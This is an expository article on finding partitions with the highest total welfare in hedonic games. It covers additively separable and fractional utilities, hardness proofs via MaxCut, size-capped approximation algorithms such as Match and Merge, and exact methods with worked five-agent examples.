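# Finding partitions with the highest total welfare in hedonic games

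## Hedonic games, total welfare and what an approximation promises

In a hedonic game, a set of agents, such as people, firms, robots or network nodes, must split into groups, and each agent's preferences depend only on who is in its own group. Researchers have used hedonic games to model research teams, coalition governments, clusters in social networks and task sharing among wireless devices (Aziz and Savani, 2016, *Hedonic games*).

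Most research on hedonic games studies which partitions are stable, meaning that no agent or group of agents wants to break away. A planner who can assign agents to groups may instead want the partition with the highest total utility. No known algorithm finds this partition quickly for every game, so much of the theory is about partitions whose total utility is provably not too far below the maximum.

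### The model

Let N be a set of n agents. A *coalition* is a nonempty subset of N, and a *partition* puts every agent in exactly one coalition. Each agent ranks the coalitions that contain it and compares two partitions by its own coalition in each. In a three-agent example from Aziz and Savani, agent 1 is indifferent between the partition {1},{2,3} and the partition in which all three are alone, because it is alone in both.

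The idea goes back to *Hedonic Coalitions* (Greenberg and Dreze, 1980), in which agents cared about both the goods they consumed and the coalition they belonged to. Later authors left out the goods. *The Stability of Hedonic Coalition Structures* (Bogomolnaia and Jackson, 2002) considers preferences over coalitions alone, and most welfare results are about the additively separable games in that paper.

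These games solve a practical problem. With 20 agents, each agent belongs to 2^19 = 524,288 possible coalitions, and nobody can write down 20 rankings of that length. In an *additively separable game* each agent i instead gives every other agent j a single number v_i(j), positive for company it likes and negative for company it dislikes. Its utility for a coalition C is the sum of those numbers:

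u_i(C) = Σ v_i(j), over all j in C other than i.

An agent on its own gets 0. Describing a game with twenty agents now takes only 380 numbers, though this rules out some preferences. In Aziz and Savani's example, each of three agents prefers being in either pair to being alone, and being alone to being with both of the others. Agent 1's preference for pairs requires v_1(2) and v_1(3) to be positive, but then their sum is positive too, so no values can represent these preferences.

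*Fractional games*, whose formal study began with Aziz, Brandl and colleagues (2017), in *Fractional Hedonic Games*, divide the same sum by the size of the coalition:

u_i(C) = (Σ v_i(j)) / |C|.

The agent itself counts towards |C|, so two agents who value each other at 6 get 3 each when they pair up. (The modified fractional game divides by |C| − 1 instead.) In an additively separable game, i gains from j joining its coalition whenever v_i(j) is positive, but in a fractional game v_i(j) must exceed i's current utility. If i's values for the members of its coalition of size k sum to S, then (S + v_i(j))/(k + 1) exceeds S/k exactly when v_i(j) exceeds S/k. Aziz and colleagues compare the two rules to total and average utilitarianism in population ethics, where the same puzzle arises about adding moderately happy people.

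They also give a six-agent game in which the two rules disagree. All values are 0 or 1. The agents form two triangles of mutual friends, and each agent has one further friend in the other triangle. If utilities are sums, keeping all six together is better, since each agent gets 3 instead of the 2 they would get in separate triangles. Fractional utilities favour separating the triangles, which gives each agent 2/3 instead of 3/6. When no value is negative, putting everybody in one coalition always maximises the sums. This makes the sum rule useless for finding communities in a network of friendships, which is a large part of the case for the fractional rule.

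Many results concern agents with cruder opinions. Dimitrov, Borm and colleagues (2004), in *Simple Priorities and Core Stability in Hedonic Games*, studied agents who sort everyone else into friends and enemies. In an *enemy-averse game* an agent wants as few enemies as possible in its coalition and uses the number of friends only to break ties. In a *friend-appreciating game* friends come first and enemies break the ties. Both are additively separable games with particular numbers. Elkind, Flammini and Varricchio (2025), in *Maximizing the Egalitarian Welfare in Friends and Enemies Games*, use

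- v_i(j) = 1 for a friend and −n for an enemy in the enemy-averse case,
- v_i(j) = 1 for a friend and −1/n for an enemy in the friend-appreciating case.

Under the first rule, one enemy outweighs any number of friends, because a coalition that contains an enemy of i has at most n − 2 friends of i, and n − 2 − n is negative. Under the second rule, one friend outweighs any number of enemies, because a coalition that contains a friend of i has at most n − 2 enemies of i, who together lower i's value by less than 1. In a three-agent game where everyone has one friend and one enemy, the coalition of all three gives each agent 1 − 3 = −2 under the first rule and 1 − 1/3 = 2/3 under the second.

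Other authors scale the numbers differently. *Strategyproof Mechanisms for Friends and Enemies Games* (Flammini, Kodric and Varricchio, 2020) uses 1/n and −1 for enemy-averse games, and Varricchio's lecture notes, *Lecture 26*, use n and −1 for friend-appreciating ones. The difference is harmless because multiplying every value in a game by the same positive number multiplies the utilities in every partition by that number, so comparisons between partitions don't change.

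### Adding up the utilities

The *social welfare* of a partition π, written SW(π), is the sum of all agents' utilities in π. In an additively separable game, this is the sum of v_i(j) over all ordered pairs (i, j) of agents who share a coalition. The *total value* V is the sum of v_i(j) over all ordered pairs, so it equals the social welfare of the *grand coalition*, which contains every agent. Leaving every agent alone gives a social welfare of 0, so the best partition never has negative welfare.

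Adding up utilities treats one agent's units of utility as comparable with another's, so an agent who doubles all its values counts for twice as much. Pagano and Schlenga (2026), in *Nash Welfare in Additively Separable Hedonic Games*, see this as a weakness because agents can compete for priority by "naming the bigger number", and they study the geometric mean of the utilities instead. Elkind and colleagues maximise the utility of the worst-off agent, because the sum can be highest when some agents fare badly.

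Here is a small game to work with. The five agents a, b, c, d and e have symmetric values, meaning that any two agents give each other the same value:

| | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | | 3 | 3 | −5 | −2 |
| **b** | 3 | | 2 | −1 | −2 |
| **c** | 3 | 2 | | 6 | −3 |
| **d** | −5 | −1 | 6 | | 2 |
| **e** | −2 | −2 | −3 | 2 | |

The total value is V = 6. Agents c and d have the strongest tie, but agent a likes c and strongly dislikes d.

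Suppose first that each agent's utility is the sum of its values for the other members of its coalition. Since these values are symmetric, social welfare is twice the sum of the pair values inside coalitions. For the partition {a,b,c},{d,e}, that sum is 3 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 10, so its social welfare is 20. A short case check proves that no partition does better. The values of the positive pairs add up to 16.

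- If c and d are apart, the partition forgoes their 6 and collects at most 10.
- If a, c and d are all together, they collect 3 + 6 − 5 = 4. Agent b adds another 4 by joining, and e only does damage, so the maximum is 8.
- If c and d are together without a, they collect 6. Agent b can add 1 by joining them or 3 by pairing with a, and e again adds nothing anywhere, so the maximum is 9.

The last case yields the runner-up, {a,b},{c,d},{e}, with a social welfare of 18. Under the fractional rule, with the same numbers, the order of the two partitions reverses:

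| | Sums: {a,b,c},{d,e} | Sums: {a,b},{c,d},{e} | Fractional: {a,b,c},{d,e} | Fractional: {a,b},{c,d},{e} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 6 | 3 | 2 | 3/2 |
| b | 5 | 3 | 5/3 | 3/2 |
| c | 5 | 6 | 5/3 | 3 |
| d | 2 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| e | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **SW** | **20** | **18** | **22/3** | **9** |

The triangle a, b, c gives higher welfare under sums because its three moderate ties add up to more than the one strong tie between c and d. The fractional rule divides the triangle's ties by three but the pair's large value by only two. Agent c would not want b to join the pair, even though c values b at 2, because c's utility would fall from 3 to 8/3. Checking all 52 partitions of the five agents confirms that 9 is the fractional optimum.

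### Why symmetric values are usually enough

For social welfare, we can assume that a game is symmetric without losing generality, even though real opinions are rarely mutual. Suppose that a values b at 7 and b values a at −1. The pair contributes 7 − 1 = 6 to social welfare if they share a coalition and nothing otherwise. Replacing both values with their average, 3, leaves both contributions unchanged, since 3 + 3 = 6.

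We can do the same for all pairs at once by replacing v_i(j) and v_j(i) with their average, w(i,j) = (v_i(j) + v_j(i))/2. For any coalition C, the sum of v_i(j) + v_j(i) over the pairs inside C equals the sum of 2w(i,j) over those pairs, so C has the same total utility under the old and new values. Dividing both sums by |C| gives the same result for fractional games. Every partition keeps its social welfare, so the best partition remains the best, and a partition within 10 per cent of it stays within 10 per cent. *Welfare Approximation in Additively Separable Hedonic Games* (Bullinger, Chatziafratis and Shahkar, 2025) uses this argument for additively separable games, and *The Power of Matching for Online Fractional Hedonic Games* (Bullinger, Romen and Schlenga, 2025) uses it for fractional ones.

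Averaging does change what individual agents get. In the example, b's value for being with a rises from −1 to 3, so b may go from wanting to leave to wanting to stay. Statements about stability therefore do not carry over to the averaged game. Statements about other welfare measures do not carry over either. Pagano and Schlenga show that averaging can raise the geometric mean from zero to a positive number.

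The argument also fails for classes that allow only certain values. In an enemy-averse game, a one-sided friendship averages to (1 − n)/2, which is neither 1 nor −n, so the averaged game is not enemy-averse. In a fractional game with values 0 and 1, it averages to 1/2. An algorithm that requires values from the class cannot take the averaged game as input.

A partition with the highest social welfare can give an agent negative utility, as another five-agent game shows. Every agent regards every other agent as a friend, except that agent 1 regards agent 2 as an enemy. With enemy-averse values, the grand coalition has 19 values of 1 and one of −5, so its social welfare is 14. Moving agent 1 out leaves four mutual friends and a social welfare of 12, and no other split does better. The best partition therefore keeps agent 1 together with an enemy, at a utility of 3 − 5 = −2.

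This cannot happen when enmity is mutual. An agent i who shares a coalition with an enemy has negative utility. By symmetry, the others in the coalition together lose as much from i's presence as i loses from theirs, so if i leaves to be alone, social welfare rises by twice that loss. Every coalition in an optimal partition of a symmetric enemy-averse game is therefore a group of mutual friends, and proofs that use this fact do not apply to games with one-sided enmity.

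The exact size of the penalty matters too, because social welfare depends on the agents' numerical values and not only on their rankings. If the penalty in the one-sided example is −25 instead of −5, every agent still ranks its coalitions in the same order, but the social welfare of the grand coalition drops from 14 to −6 and the grand coalition is no longer optimal.

### Hard problems and approximate answers

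A game has finitely many partitions, so a best one exists and a computer could in principle try them all. Five agents have 52 partitions, ten have 115,975, and twenty have more than 51 trillion. Computer scientists usually count an algorithm as efficient if it runs in *polynomial time*, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the input. With n agents, an algorithm that takes n³ steps does eight times as much work when the number of agents doubles, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps does twice as much work for each agent added.

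*NP-hardness* is the standard evidence that a problem has no polynomial-time algorithm. The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which one can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. "Does this game have a partition with social welfare at least 20?" is such a question, since checking a given partition takes only some addition. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would provide one for every question in NP, including many scheduling, routing and packing problems for which decades of research have found none. Most researchers believe that no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm (the conjecture P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it.

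Maximising social welfare belongs to this group. Aziz, Brandt and Seedig (2010), in *Optimal Partitions in Additively Separable Hedonic Games*, proved that it is NP-hard in the strong sense, which means that it remains NP-hard even when all the values are small whole numbers. This is a worst-case result, and many individual games are easy, including the five-agent game, which took three lines to solve.

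One way around the difficulty is to accept a partition that is good but perhaps not the best. Let π* be a partition with maximum social welfare and let c be a number of at least 1. A partition π is a *c-approximation* if

c · SW(π) ≥ SW(π*).

A 1-approximation is an optimal partition, and a 2-approximation has at least half the optimal welfare. A c-approximation algorithm runs in polynomial time and returns a c-approximation for every game in its intended class. If the algorithm makes random choices, the guarantee usually applies to the expected welfare of its output. Some papers use the inverse ratio, so what Bullinger, Romen and Schlenga call a ½-approximation is a 2-approximation here.

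In the five-agent game with sums, {a,b},{c,d},{e} is a 10/9-approximation, since its welfare is 18 and the optimum is 20. It is also the game's *maximum-weight matching*, the partition into pairs and single agents whose pairs have the highest total value. Such a matching can be found in polynomial time in any game, and it is always a 2-approximation in fractional games and an n-approximation in additively separable ones.

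With five agents, the general guarantee for sums is c = 5, while the matching achieves 10/9. Such gaps are common because a guarantee has to hold even for the worst game in the class, so it gives only a lower bound on welfare. When c grows with n, this bound can be very low. For 100 agents, an n-approximation guarantees only one per cent of the optimum. Even that is better than leaving everyone alone, which has welfare 0 and so is not a c-approximation for any c when the optimum is positive.

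We also learn little from a good ratio about who ends up with whom. The two partitions in the example differ by 10 per cent in welfare, but a and b are the only two agents who are together in both. The matching may therefore satisfy someone who needs high welfare, but it is much less useful for finding out which agents belong together.

### Welfare without stability

Three other notions in the literature describe whether agents would accept a partition. A partition is *Nash stable* if no single agent would gain by moving to another existing coalition or being alone. It is *core stable* if no group of agents could form a new coalition in which they are all better off. It is *Pareto optimal* if no other partition makes some agent better off and none worse off.

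Stability matters most when agents are free to move, but often a planner assigns them to groups and can hold them to the assignment, as when a school makes up classes or a manager staffs projects. Pagano and Schlenga therefore consider welfare goals especially suitable when a central coordinator can implement the result. Bullinger, Chatziafratis and Shahkar describe a staffing problem in which each team should have at most one project manager, one software engineer and so on. They express this restriction as large negative values between people with the same role, and form the teams by maximising social welfare. Such a planner might still worry about resentment or people quitting. That is a reason to check stability after finding a good partition, though not necessarily a reason to require it from the start.

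An analyst clustering a network has even less reason to require stability. The agents are web pages or customers in a database, the values measure their similarity, and a data point cannot leave its cluster by choice. *Welfare Maximization in Fractional Hedonic Games* (Aziz, Gaspers and colleagues) treats welfare-maximising partitions as desirable clusterings of a graph for their own sake. The related problem of *correlation clustering* also groups similar items, but its objective rewards separating dissimilar pairs, whereas social welfare counts only the values within groups.

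Maximizing welfare without requiring stability can still produce a stable partition. Bogomolnaia and Jackson showed that in a symmetric additively separable game, any partition with maximum social welfare is Nash stable.

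## Telling easy instances from hard ones

In an additively separable game, the grand coalition is optimal if none of the averages w(i,j) is negative, and it is optimal to leave every player alone if none is positive. Because only the signs of these averages matter here, even a game with many one-sided dislikes can be trivial to solve.

A more general test covers both cases. It uses a network that links two agents whenever their average value is positive. Agents from different connected pieces of this network never need to share a coalition, because splitting a coalition along the pieces separates only pairs with zero or negative values and so cannot lower welfare. We can therefore treat each piece as a separate game. If a piece contains no negative pair, keeping it together is optimal, because this includes all its positive values and no negative ones. For example, a game of 60 agents that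 consists of 15 circles of mutual friends is easy, however much agents from different circles dislike each other.

The problem is also easy when coalitions can have at most two agents, whatever the signs of the agents' values. The best partition is then a maximum-weight matching, as Levinger, Hazon and colleagues note in *Coalition Formation with Bounded Coalition Size* (2024). Matching algorithms can find it without trying every possible pairing, of which there are more than 654 million for 20 agents.

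### Why mixed signs cause trouble

In the running example, the positive pairs are a–b, a–c, b–c, c–d and d–e. They connect all five agents into a single network, but the other five pairs are negative. This can happen because friendship is not transitive. For example, c gets on with both a and d, but a and d clash.

The positive pairs add up to 16, so no partition can have a social welfare above 32. Because of the conflict among a, c and d, a partition must separate a from c and lose 3, separate c from d and lose 6, or keep all three together and include the −5 between a and d. It loses at least 3 in pair values, or 6 in welfare, which lowers the upper bound to 26. Such bounds are useful even when the optimum can't be found. The matching {a,b},{c,d},{e} has a welfare of 18, so the bound of 26 is enough to prove that it is a 1.45-approximation in this game.

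Two other triples contain the same kind of conflict. Agent c likes b and d, who dislike each other at −1, and d likes c and e, who dislike each other at −3. Suppose we resolve each conflict on its own with the least loss of welfare, by separating a from c, accepting the −1 between b and d, and separating d from e. This puts b, c and d together, so a is also separated from b. The result is {b,c,d},{a},{e}, with a welfare of only 14. The optimal partition separates c from d, the strongest tie in the game, which resolves all three conflicts at once and leaves a welfare of 20. This is easy to see with five agents, but with 50, hundreds of overlapping conflicts can make it very hard to find which ties to break for the smallest total loss.

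### The hardness proof

Aziz and colleagues proved in *Optimal Partitions in Additively Separable Hedonic Games* that finding a partition with the highest total welfare is NP-hard in these games. Their proof is a *reduction*, which translates every instance of a problem known to be NP-hard into a hedonic game, so a fast algorithm for the games would also solve that problem quickly.

The hard problem is MaxCut. Its input is a network whose links have positive weights, and the task is to divide the nodes into two sides so that the links between the sides have the largest possible total weight. Let the network have p nodes and let W be the total weight of its links. The game has p + 2 agents, one for each node and two extra agents, which we can call hubs. All values are symmetric:

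- two node agents value each other at minus the weight of the link between them, or at 0 if there is no link,
- a node agent and a hub value each other at W,
- the two hubs value each other at −(p + 1)W.

These numbers force every optimal partition into the shape of a cut.

1. The hubs are apart. If they shared a coalition, moving one of them out would remove the −(p + 1)W between them and cost at most pW in ties to node agents, so the sum of pair values would rise by at least W.
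2. Every node agent is with a hub. Suppose that one is not. Its links have a total weight of at most W, so to at least one of the two hub coalitions they add up to at most W/2. Joining that coalition gains W and costs at most W/2. Leaving the old coalition costs nothing, since no two node agents value each other positively.
3. The partition therefore consists of two coalitions, each with one hub, and the node agents are divided between them. They collect pW from their hubs. The links within the two sides cost W minus the weight of the cut. The sum of pair values is pW − (W − cut), and social welfare is twice that:

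SW = 2((p − 1)W + cut).

Since p and W are fixed, the partition with the highest welfare gives the largest cut.

Take a network of three nodes x, y and z, with weights of 3 for the link x–y, 2 for y–z and 1 for x–z. Then W = 6, a node agent and a hub value each other at 6, and the hubs value each other at −24. There are four ways to divide the node agents between the hubs:

| With one hub | With the other hub | Weight of the cut | SW |
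|---|---|---|---|
| x, z | y | 5 | 34 |
| y, z | x | 4 | 32 |
| x, y | z | 3 | 30 |
| x, y, z | nobody | 0 | 24 |

For the first row, the pair values in the coalition of x, z and their hub sum to 6 + 6 − 1 = 11, and y and its hub add 6. The total is 17, and twice that is 34, which matches the formula.

### Small values do not help

A problem is NP-hard *in the strong sense* if it stays NP-hard even when its numbers are limited to some polynomial in the input's length. Not every NP-hard problem stays hard under that limit. For example, dividing a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums is NP-hard only because the numbers may be enormous. A computer can solve it by keeping a table of all the sums it can reach, which takes at most about 2.5 million steps for 50 numbers below 1,000.

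Restricting the game to small values probably doesn't make social welfare easy to maximize. MaxCut is NP-hard even when every link has weight 1. W is then the number of links, so a network of 20 nodes has a W of at most 190, and no value in the game exceeds 21 × 190 = 3,990 in absolute value. A planner therefore doesn't escape the difficulty by asking people to rate each other on a coarse scale or by rounding their answers.

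One might still suspect that the strong dislike between the hubs is to blame. It is not, because the problem is NP-hard even for symmetric games in which every value is 1 or −1. In another version of their paper, Aziz and colleagues derive the theorem from correlation clustering, where the aim is to maximise agreements: similar pairs inside a group plus dissimilar pairs in different groups. Call a pair similar if its value is 1 and dissimilar if its value is −1, and let D be the number of dissimilar pairs. The dissimilar pairs in different groups number D minus those that share a group, so

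agreements = (similar pairs inside − dissimilar pairs inside) + D = SW/2 + D.

D is the same for every partition, so whatever maximises agreements also maximises welfare.

If we keep only the signs in the running example, there are five similar and five dissimilar pairs. The partition {a,b,c},{d,e} gets nine of the ten pairs right, all except c–d, and its welfare is 2 × (9 − 5) = 8. No partition gets all ten right, because a, c and d conflict, so this one is optimal.

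The two problems have the same best partitions but not the same approximation guarantees. Putting each agent in its own coalition gets all five dissimilar pairs right, which is more than half the maximum of nine agreements, but its welfare is 0. An algorithm that finds many agreements may therefore be useless for welfare. Bullinger and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it was still an open question whether symmetric games with values of −1 and 1 have a c-approximation algorithm for any constant c.

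### Limits on coalition size

Many planners face a cap k on coalition size, because cars have a fixed number of seats and offices a fixed number of desks. When all values are non-negative, the problem is easy without a cap because the grand coalition is optimal. It is also easy with a cap of two, but hard with a fixed cap of three or more.

Fioravantes, Gahlawat and Melissinos (2025), in *Exact Algorithms and Lower Bounds for Forming Coalitions of Constrained Maximum Size*, trace the hardness for a cap of three to Partition into Triangles, the problem of deciding whether the nodes of a network can be divided into groups of three mutually linked nodes. In the corresponding game, the nodes are agents who value those they are linked to at 1 and all others at 0. With at most three agents per coalition, no agent can get more than 2, so the social welfare of n agents is at most 2n. It reaches 2n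 exactly when every agent is in a coalition of three mutually linked agents. A fast algorithm for computing the maximum welfare would therefore solve Partition into Triangles, which is NP-hard even for networks in which no node has more than four links.

Two games with six agents show why counting friends isn't enough. In the game with two triangles from the previous section, every agent has two friends in its own triangle and one in the other. With coalitions capped at three agents, each triangle can form a coalition, for a total welfare of 12. In the second game, the agents form two rows of three, and each agent is friends with exactly the three agents in the other row. Everyone still has three friends, but no three agents are all friends with each other. Under the same cap, a coalition contains at most two friendships, so the maximum welfare is 8.

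The problem is no easier with larger caps. Levinger and colleagues reduce the question of whether a network splits into groups of k mutual friends to the same question for groups of k + 1. They take a network with n nodes, where k divides n, and add n/k new nodes, linking each to every old node but not to any other new node. If the enlarged network splits into groups of k + 1 mutual friends, there are exactly n/k groups. No group can contain two new nodes, so each contains exactly one, and removing the new nodes leaves the old network split into groups of k. Conversely, if the old network splits into groups of k, adding one new node to each gives groups of k + 1. With 12 nodes and k = 3, for example, four new nodes turn four triangles into four groups of four.

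### Match and Merge

For a size cap k of three or more, Levinger and colleagues propose a polynomial-time algorithm called Match and Merge. It assumes symmetric, non-negative values and runs for k − 1 rounds. The first round computes a maximum-weight matching and merges each matched pair into a single node. Each later round computes another matching between the coalitions that grew in the previous round and the agents who are still alone. Each coalition therefore gains at most one agent per round and ends with at most k members.

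When all values are 0 or 1, the result is a (k − 1)-approximation. The proof excludes agents who are both alone in the optimal partition and unmatched after the first round, then shows that the output's total welfare is at least the number of remaining agents. The optimal partition gives each remaining agent at most k − 1, since a coalition has room for at most k − 1 of an agent's friends.

With general non-negative values, the ratio is k if k is odd and k − 1 if k is even. The proof uses only the first matching and treats the members of each coalition in the optimal partition as teams in a sports league, where every team plays every other team once. A league of s teams needs s − 1 rounds if s is even and s rounds if s is odd, because with an odd number one team has to sit out each round. Leagues of three and four teams, for example, both need three rounds. Each round is a matching, and together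 the rounds contain every pair exactly once. At least one round must therefore have at least the average share of the coalition's total pair value, which is a third for a coalition of three or four. Choosing the best round in every coalition gives a matching of all the agents, and the maximum-weight matching is at least as good. The later steps of the algorithm only add to its value.

This argument also works with negative values, since dropping the negative pairs from a round only improves it. A maximum-weight matching on its own therefore has the same guarantee in every additively separable game with a cap. In the running example with a cap of three, {a,b,c},{d,e} is still allowed and optimal at 20. The matching achieves 18, well above the guaranteed third of the optimum.

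The algorithm can also do as badly as its guarantee permits. In the game with two triangles, all six agents can be paired at once, so the first round pairs them all and leaves nobody to add in the second. The algorithm stops at a welfare of 6 when the optimum is 12, a ratio of exactly 2, or k − 1. Levinger, Azaria and Hazon (2023) state in *Social Aware Coalition Formation with Bounded Coalition Size* that the ratio for values of 0 and 1 is tight for every cap of three or more. Extending the algorithm to join any two finished coalitions that fit under the cap and gain from joining does not improve the ratio for a cap of three. In this game, for instance, joining two pairs would exceed the cap.

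Levinger and colleagues call a better approximation algorithm an important open problem. When the cap is a small constant, though, research on *weighted k-set packing* already provides one. That problem is to choose disjoint sets with the largest total weight from a list of weighted sets, each with at most k elements. We apply it by listing every coalition of at most k agents whose total utility is positive, with that utility as its weight. Agents outside the chosen sets stay alone. *An Improved Approximation for Maximum Weighted k-Set Packing* (Thiery and Ward, 2023) obtains a ratio of (k + 1)/2, and 1.786 for k = 3, by local search, which starts from some packing and keeps swapping sets in and out. For large k, *Improved Approximation for Weighted k-Set Packing via a Simple Two-Phase Approach* (Taziki and Zenklusen, 2026) lowers the ratio to about 0.4226k plus a term that grows like log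 k.

When coalitions have at most three agents and all values are 0 or 1, a ratio of 5/3 follows from a result that Zhao and Xiao (2024) cite in *An Improved Approximation Algorithm for Metric Triangle Packing*. That result is for networks that must be divided entirely into triples, but it applies here too because we can fill any smaller coalition with dummy agents. We add 2n of them, each with a value of 0 to and from everyone.

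| Cap | Values | Match and Merge | Packing algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 and 1 | 2 | 5/3 |
| 3 | non-negative | 3 | 1.786 |
| 4 | non-negative | 3 | 2.5 |
| 5 | non-negative | 5 | 3 |

The better ratios take more computing time because the possible coalitions must be listed. With 20 agents and a cap of three, there are only 1,330 coalitions of two or three agents, but with 100 agents and a cap of five, there are about 79 million coalitions of two to five. Match and Merge needs no such list, and when values are 0 or 1, its running time grows only like k·n^2.5. For large groups, it may be the only practical choice of the two.

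### A checklist for a game in hand

The checks below are all quick compared with solving the game, except that recognising a tree-like network may itself take some work.

1. *Signs of the values.* Average the two values in each pair, link the positive pairs and split the game into connected pieces. Any piece without a negative pair can stay together. A piece with mixed signs may be hard, and the size of the negative values then matters for approximation. In friend-appreciating games a constant ratio is possible, while in enemy-averse games no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a ratio of n^(1−ε), for any fixed ε > 0, unless P = NP.

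2. *Size cap.* With a cap of two, compute a maximum-weight matching and stop, because it is optimal. With a small cap of three or more, use a packing algorithm if the list of coalitions is manageable. Otherwise use Match and Merge for non-negative values and a plain matching for mixed ones.

3. *Total value.* If V is at least 0 and there is no cap, a randomised algorithm guarantees a ratio that grows only like log n. It pays to compute V separately for each piece from the first check. Dislikes between pieces no longer count, so every piece may pass even if the whole game fails. The running example has only one piece, and it passes with V = 6.

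4. *Shape of the network.* Now link every pair whose average value is not zero, including the negative ones. If this network is tree-like, an exact solution may be within reach even for many agents, and Fioravantes and colleagues show that this remains true under a small size cap. A low number of links per agent is not enough, as the triangle problem shows.

5. *Utility rule.* The checks so far assume that utilities are sums. In a fractional game, everyone should still be alone if no value is positive, and a maximum-weight matching is still optimal under a cap of two, since every pair's welfare is simply halved. But a fractional game without negative values is no longer easy, and a reduction from the triangle problem proves it NP-hard even for values of 0 and 1. In return, a maximum-weight matching always achieves at least half of the optimum.

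## Solving a game exactly: small games and sparse networks

Some games have mixed pieces left after the checks in the previous section. An exact solution may still be possible if the pieces are small or most pairs of agents are indifferent to each other.

### Dynamic programming over subsets

Listing every partition repeats a lot of work. In the running example, the best way to split c, d and e is the same whether a and b share a coalition or not, so it makes sense to work it out once and store the answer. *Dynamic programming* does this for every subset S of the agents, from the smallest to the largest:

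best(S) = max [value(C) + best(S without C)], over all coalitions C in S that contain the first agent of S.

Here value(C) is the total utility of C's members, and best of the empty set is 0. The formula is correct because the first agent of S must belong to some coalition C, and the agents outside C contribute most when they are split optimally. If the computer also stores the C that gives the maximum for each S, it can recover the optimal partition.

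The last step for the running example looks like this, with pair values instead of welfare (which is twice as much):

| Coalition of a | Pair values inside it | Best split of the others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a} | 0 | {b,c,d},{e}: 7 | 7 |
| {a,b} | 3 | {c,d},{e}: 6 | 9 |
| {a,e} | −2 | {b,c,d}: 7 | 5 |
| {a,b,c} | 8 | {d,e}: 2 | **10** |
| {a,b,c,d} | 8 | {e}: 0 | 8 |
| everyone | 3 | nobody left | 3 |

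The ten coalitions missing from the table give at most 5. The maximum is 10, which gives a welfare of 20 and matches the result of the case check.

The method takes about 3^n steps, because each agent is either in C, in S but outside C, or outside S. Requiring C to contain the first agent roughly halves this number. For 20 agents, the method takes about 3.5 billion steps, compared with about 5.2 × 10^13 partitions. It takes fewer steps than there are partitions only from nine agents on. For five agents, it takes 3^5 = 243 steps, while there are only 52 partitions. Each further agent triples the time and doubles the memory. At 30 agents, the method would need about 2 × 10^14 steps and a table with a billion entries, so the practical limit is somewhere in the twenties.

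Voice, Polukarov and Jennings (2012), in *Coalition Structure Generation over Graphs*, trace the method to work by Yeh in 1986 and by Rothkopf, Pekeč and Harstad in 1998. A later version by Rahwan and Jennings skips about two thirds of the splits. Neither version produces a partition until it finishes. Other algorithms search through the partitions by coalition size and can return the best one found so far if stopped early. Their worst case is much slower, at about n^n steps, but Voice and colleagues report that they are usually faster in practice.

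Dynamic programming over subsets works for any value(C), so it solves fractional games without modification. It handles a size cap by skipping coalitions that are too large. With 20 agents and a cap of three, the first agent of a set has at most 191 possible coalitions, so about 200 million steps are enough. If an additively separable game splits into pieces, the running time depends mainly on the largest piece. Three pieces of 20 agents take three times as long as one, whereas solving all 60 agents together would take about 3^60 steps, which is infeasible.

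### The integer program

For larger games, we can write the problem as an *integer program*, in which we choose whole numbers to maximise a linear expression under linear constraints. Grötschel and Wakabayashi did this in 1989 for *clique partitioning*, the problem of dividing the nodes of a weighted network into groups to maximise the total weight of the links within groups. This is the same problem as maximising welfare in a symmetric additively separable game.

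The program has one variable x_ij for each pair of agents, which is 1 if i and j share a coalition and 0 if they don't. For the running example, it has ten variables:

maximise 3x_ab + 3x_ac − 5x_ad − 2x_ae + 2x_bc − x_bd − 2x_be + 6x_cd − 3x_ce + 2x_de.

Without constraints, a solver would set the five positive pairs to 1 and the rest to 0. But then a would be with c, and c with d, while a and d were apart. The constraints

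x_ij + x_jk − x_ik ≤ 1

rule this out: if i is with j and j is with k, then i must be with k. Each triple of agents needs three such constraints, one for each choice of the agent in the middle. For a, c and d they are

- x_ac + x_cd − x_ad ≤ 1,
- x_ac + x_ad − x_cd ≤ 1,
- x_ad + x_cd − x_ac ≤ 1.

Five agents form ten triples, so there are 30 constraints. With 100 agents, there are 4,950 variables and 485,100 constraints.

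Many of the constraints are unnecessary. We can drop x_ij + x_jk − x_ik ≤ 1 whenever neither i–j nor j–k has a positive value. Without these constraints, the positive pairs that a solution sets to 1 still link the agents into groups. Each link is a positive pair, so the remaining constraints force all the agents in a group to be together. The solution may also set some pairs from different groups to 1, but these have no positive value, so resetting them to 0 does not lower the total welfare. In the running example, this removes six constraints and leaves 24.

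Capping coalition size at k requires only one more constraint for each agent i, that the sum of x_ij over all other agents j is at most k − 1. Fractional games are harder to formulate this way because dividing by coalition size makes the objective non-linear.

### An upper bound from the relaxation

Solving an integer program is NP-hard in general. If we let the variables take any value between 0 and 1, it becomes a *linear program*, called the *relaxation*, which computers can solve in polynomial time. Every partition still satisfies the constraints, so the relaxation's maximum is at least as high as the best partition's value. Twice that maximum is an upper bound on social welfare.

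In the running example, we can find this bound by hand. Add up the following inequalities after multiplying each by the number in front:

- 3 × (x_ac + x_cd − x_ad ≤ 1)
- 1 × (x_bc + x_cd − x_bd ≤ 1)
- 2 × (x_cd + x_de − x_ce ≤ 1)
- 3 × (x_ab ≤ 1)
- 1 × (x_bc ≤ 1)

The result is

3x_ab + 3x_ac + 2x_bc + 6x_cd + 2x_de − 3x_ad − x_bd − 2x_ce ≤ 10.

The objective has the same positive terms and subtracts at least as much for every negative pair, so it is also at most 10, and no partition has a welfare above 20. The partition {a,b,c},{d,e} has a welfare of 20, so it is optimal.

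The first three inequalities correspond to the three conflicts from the previous section, and their multipliers add up to the 6 between c and d. Using only the conflict among a, c and d gave a bound of 26. A linear programming solver finds the best multipliers, and anyone can then check the bound by addition without trusting the solver.

A partition is guaranteed to be a c-approximation, where c is the bound divided by the partition's welfare. For the matching {a,b},{c,d},{e}, the new bound lowers c from 1.45 to 10/9.

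The relaxation is not always this accurate. Suppose a hub h and each of three other agents, p, q and r, value each other at 1, while p, q and r value one another at −1. The best partition has a welfare of 2, for example with h and p together. But the relaxation also allows x_hp = x_hq = x_hr = 1/2 with all other variables 0, which puts the hub "half together" with each of the others and gives a bound of 3. With m such agents around the hub, the optimum stays at 2 while the bound rises to m, so with 20 agents the bound is ten times the optimum.

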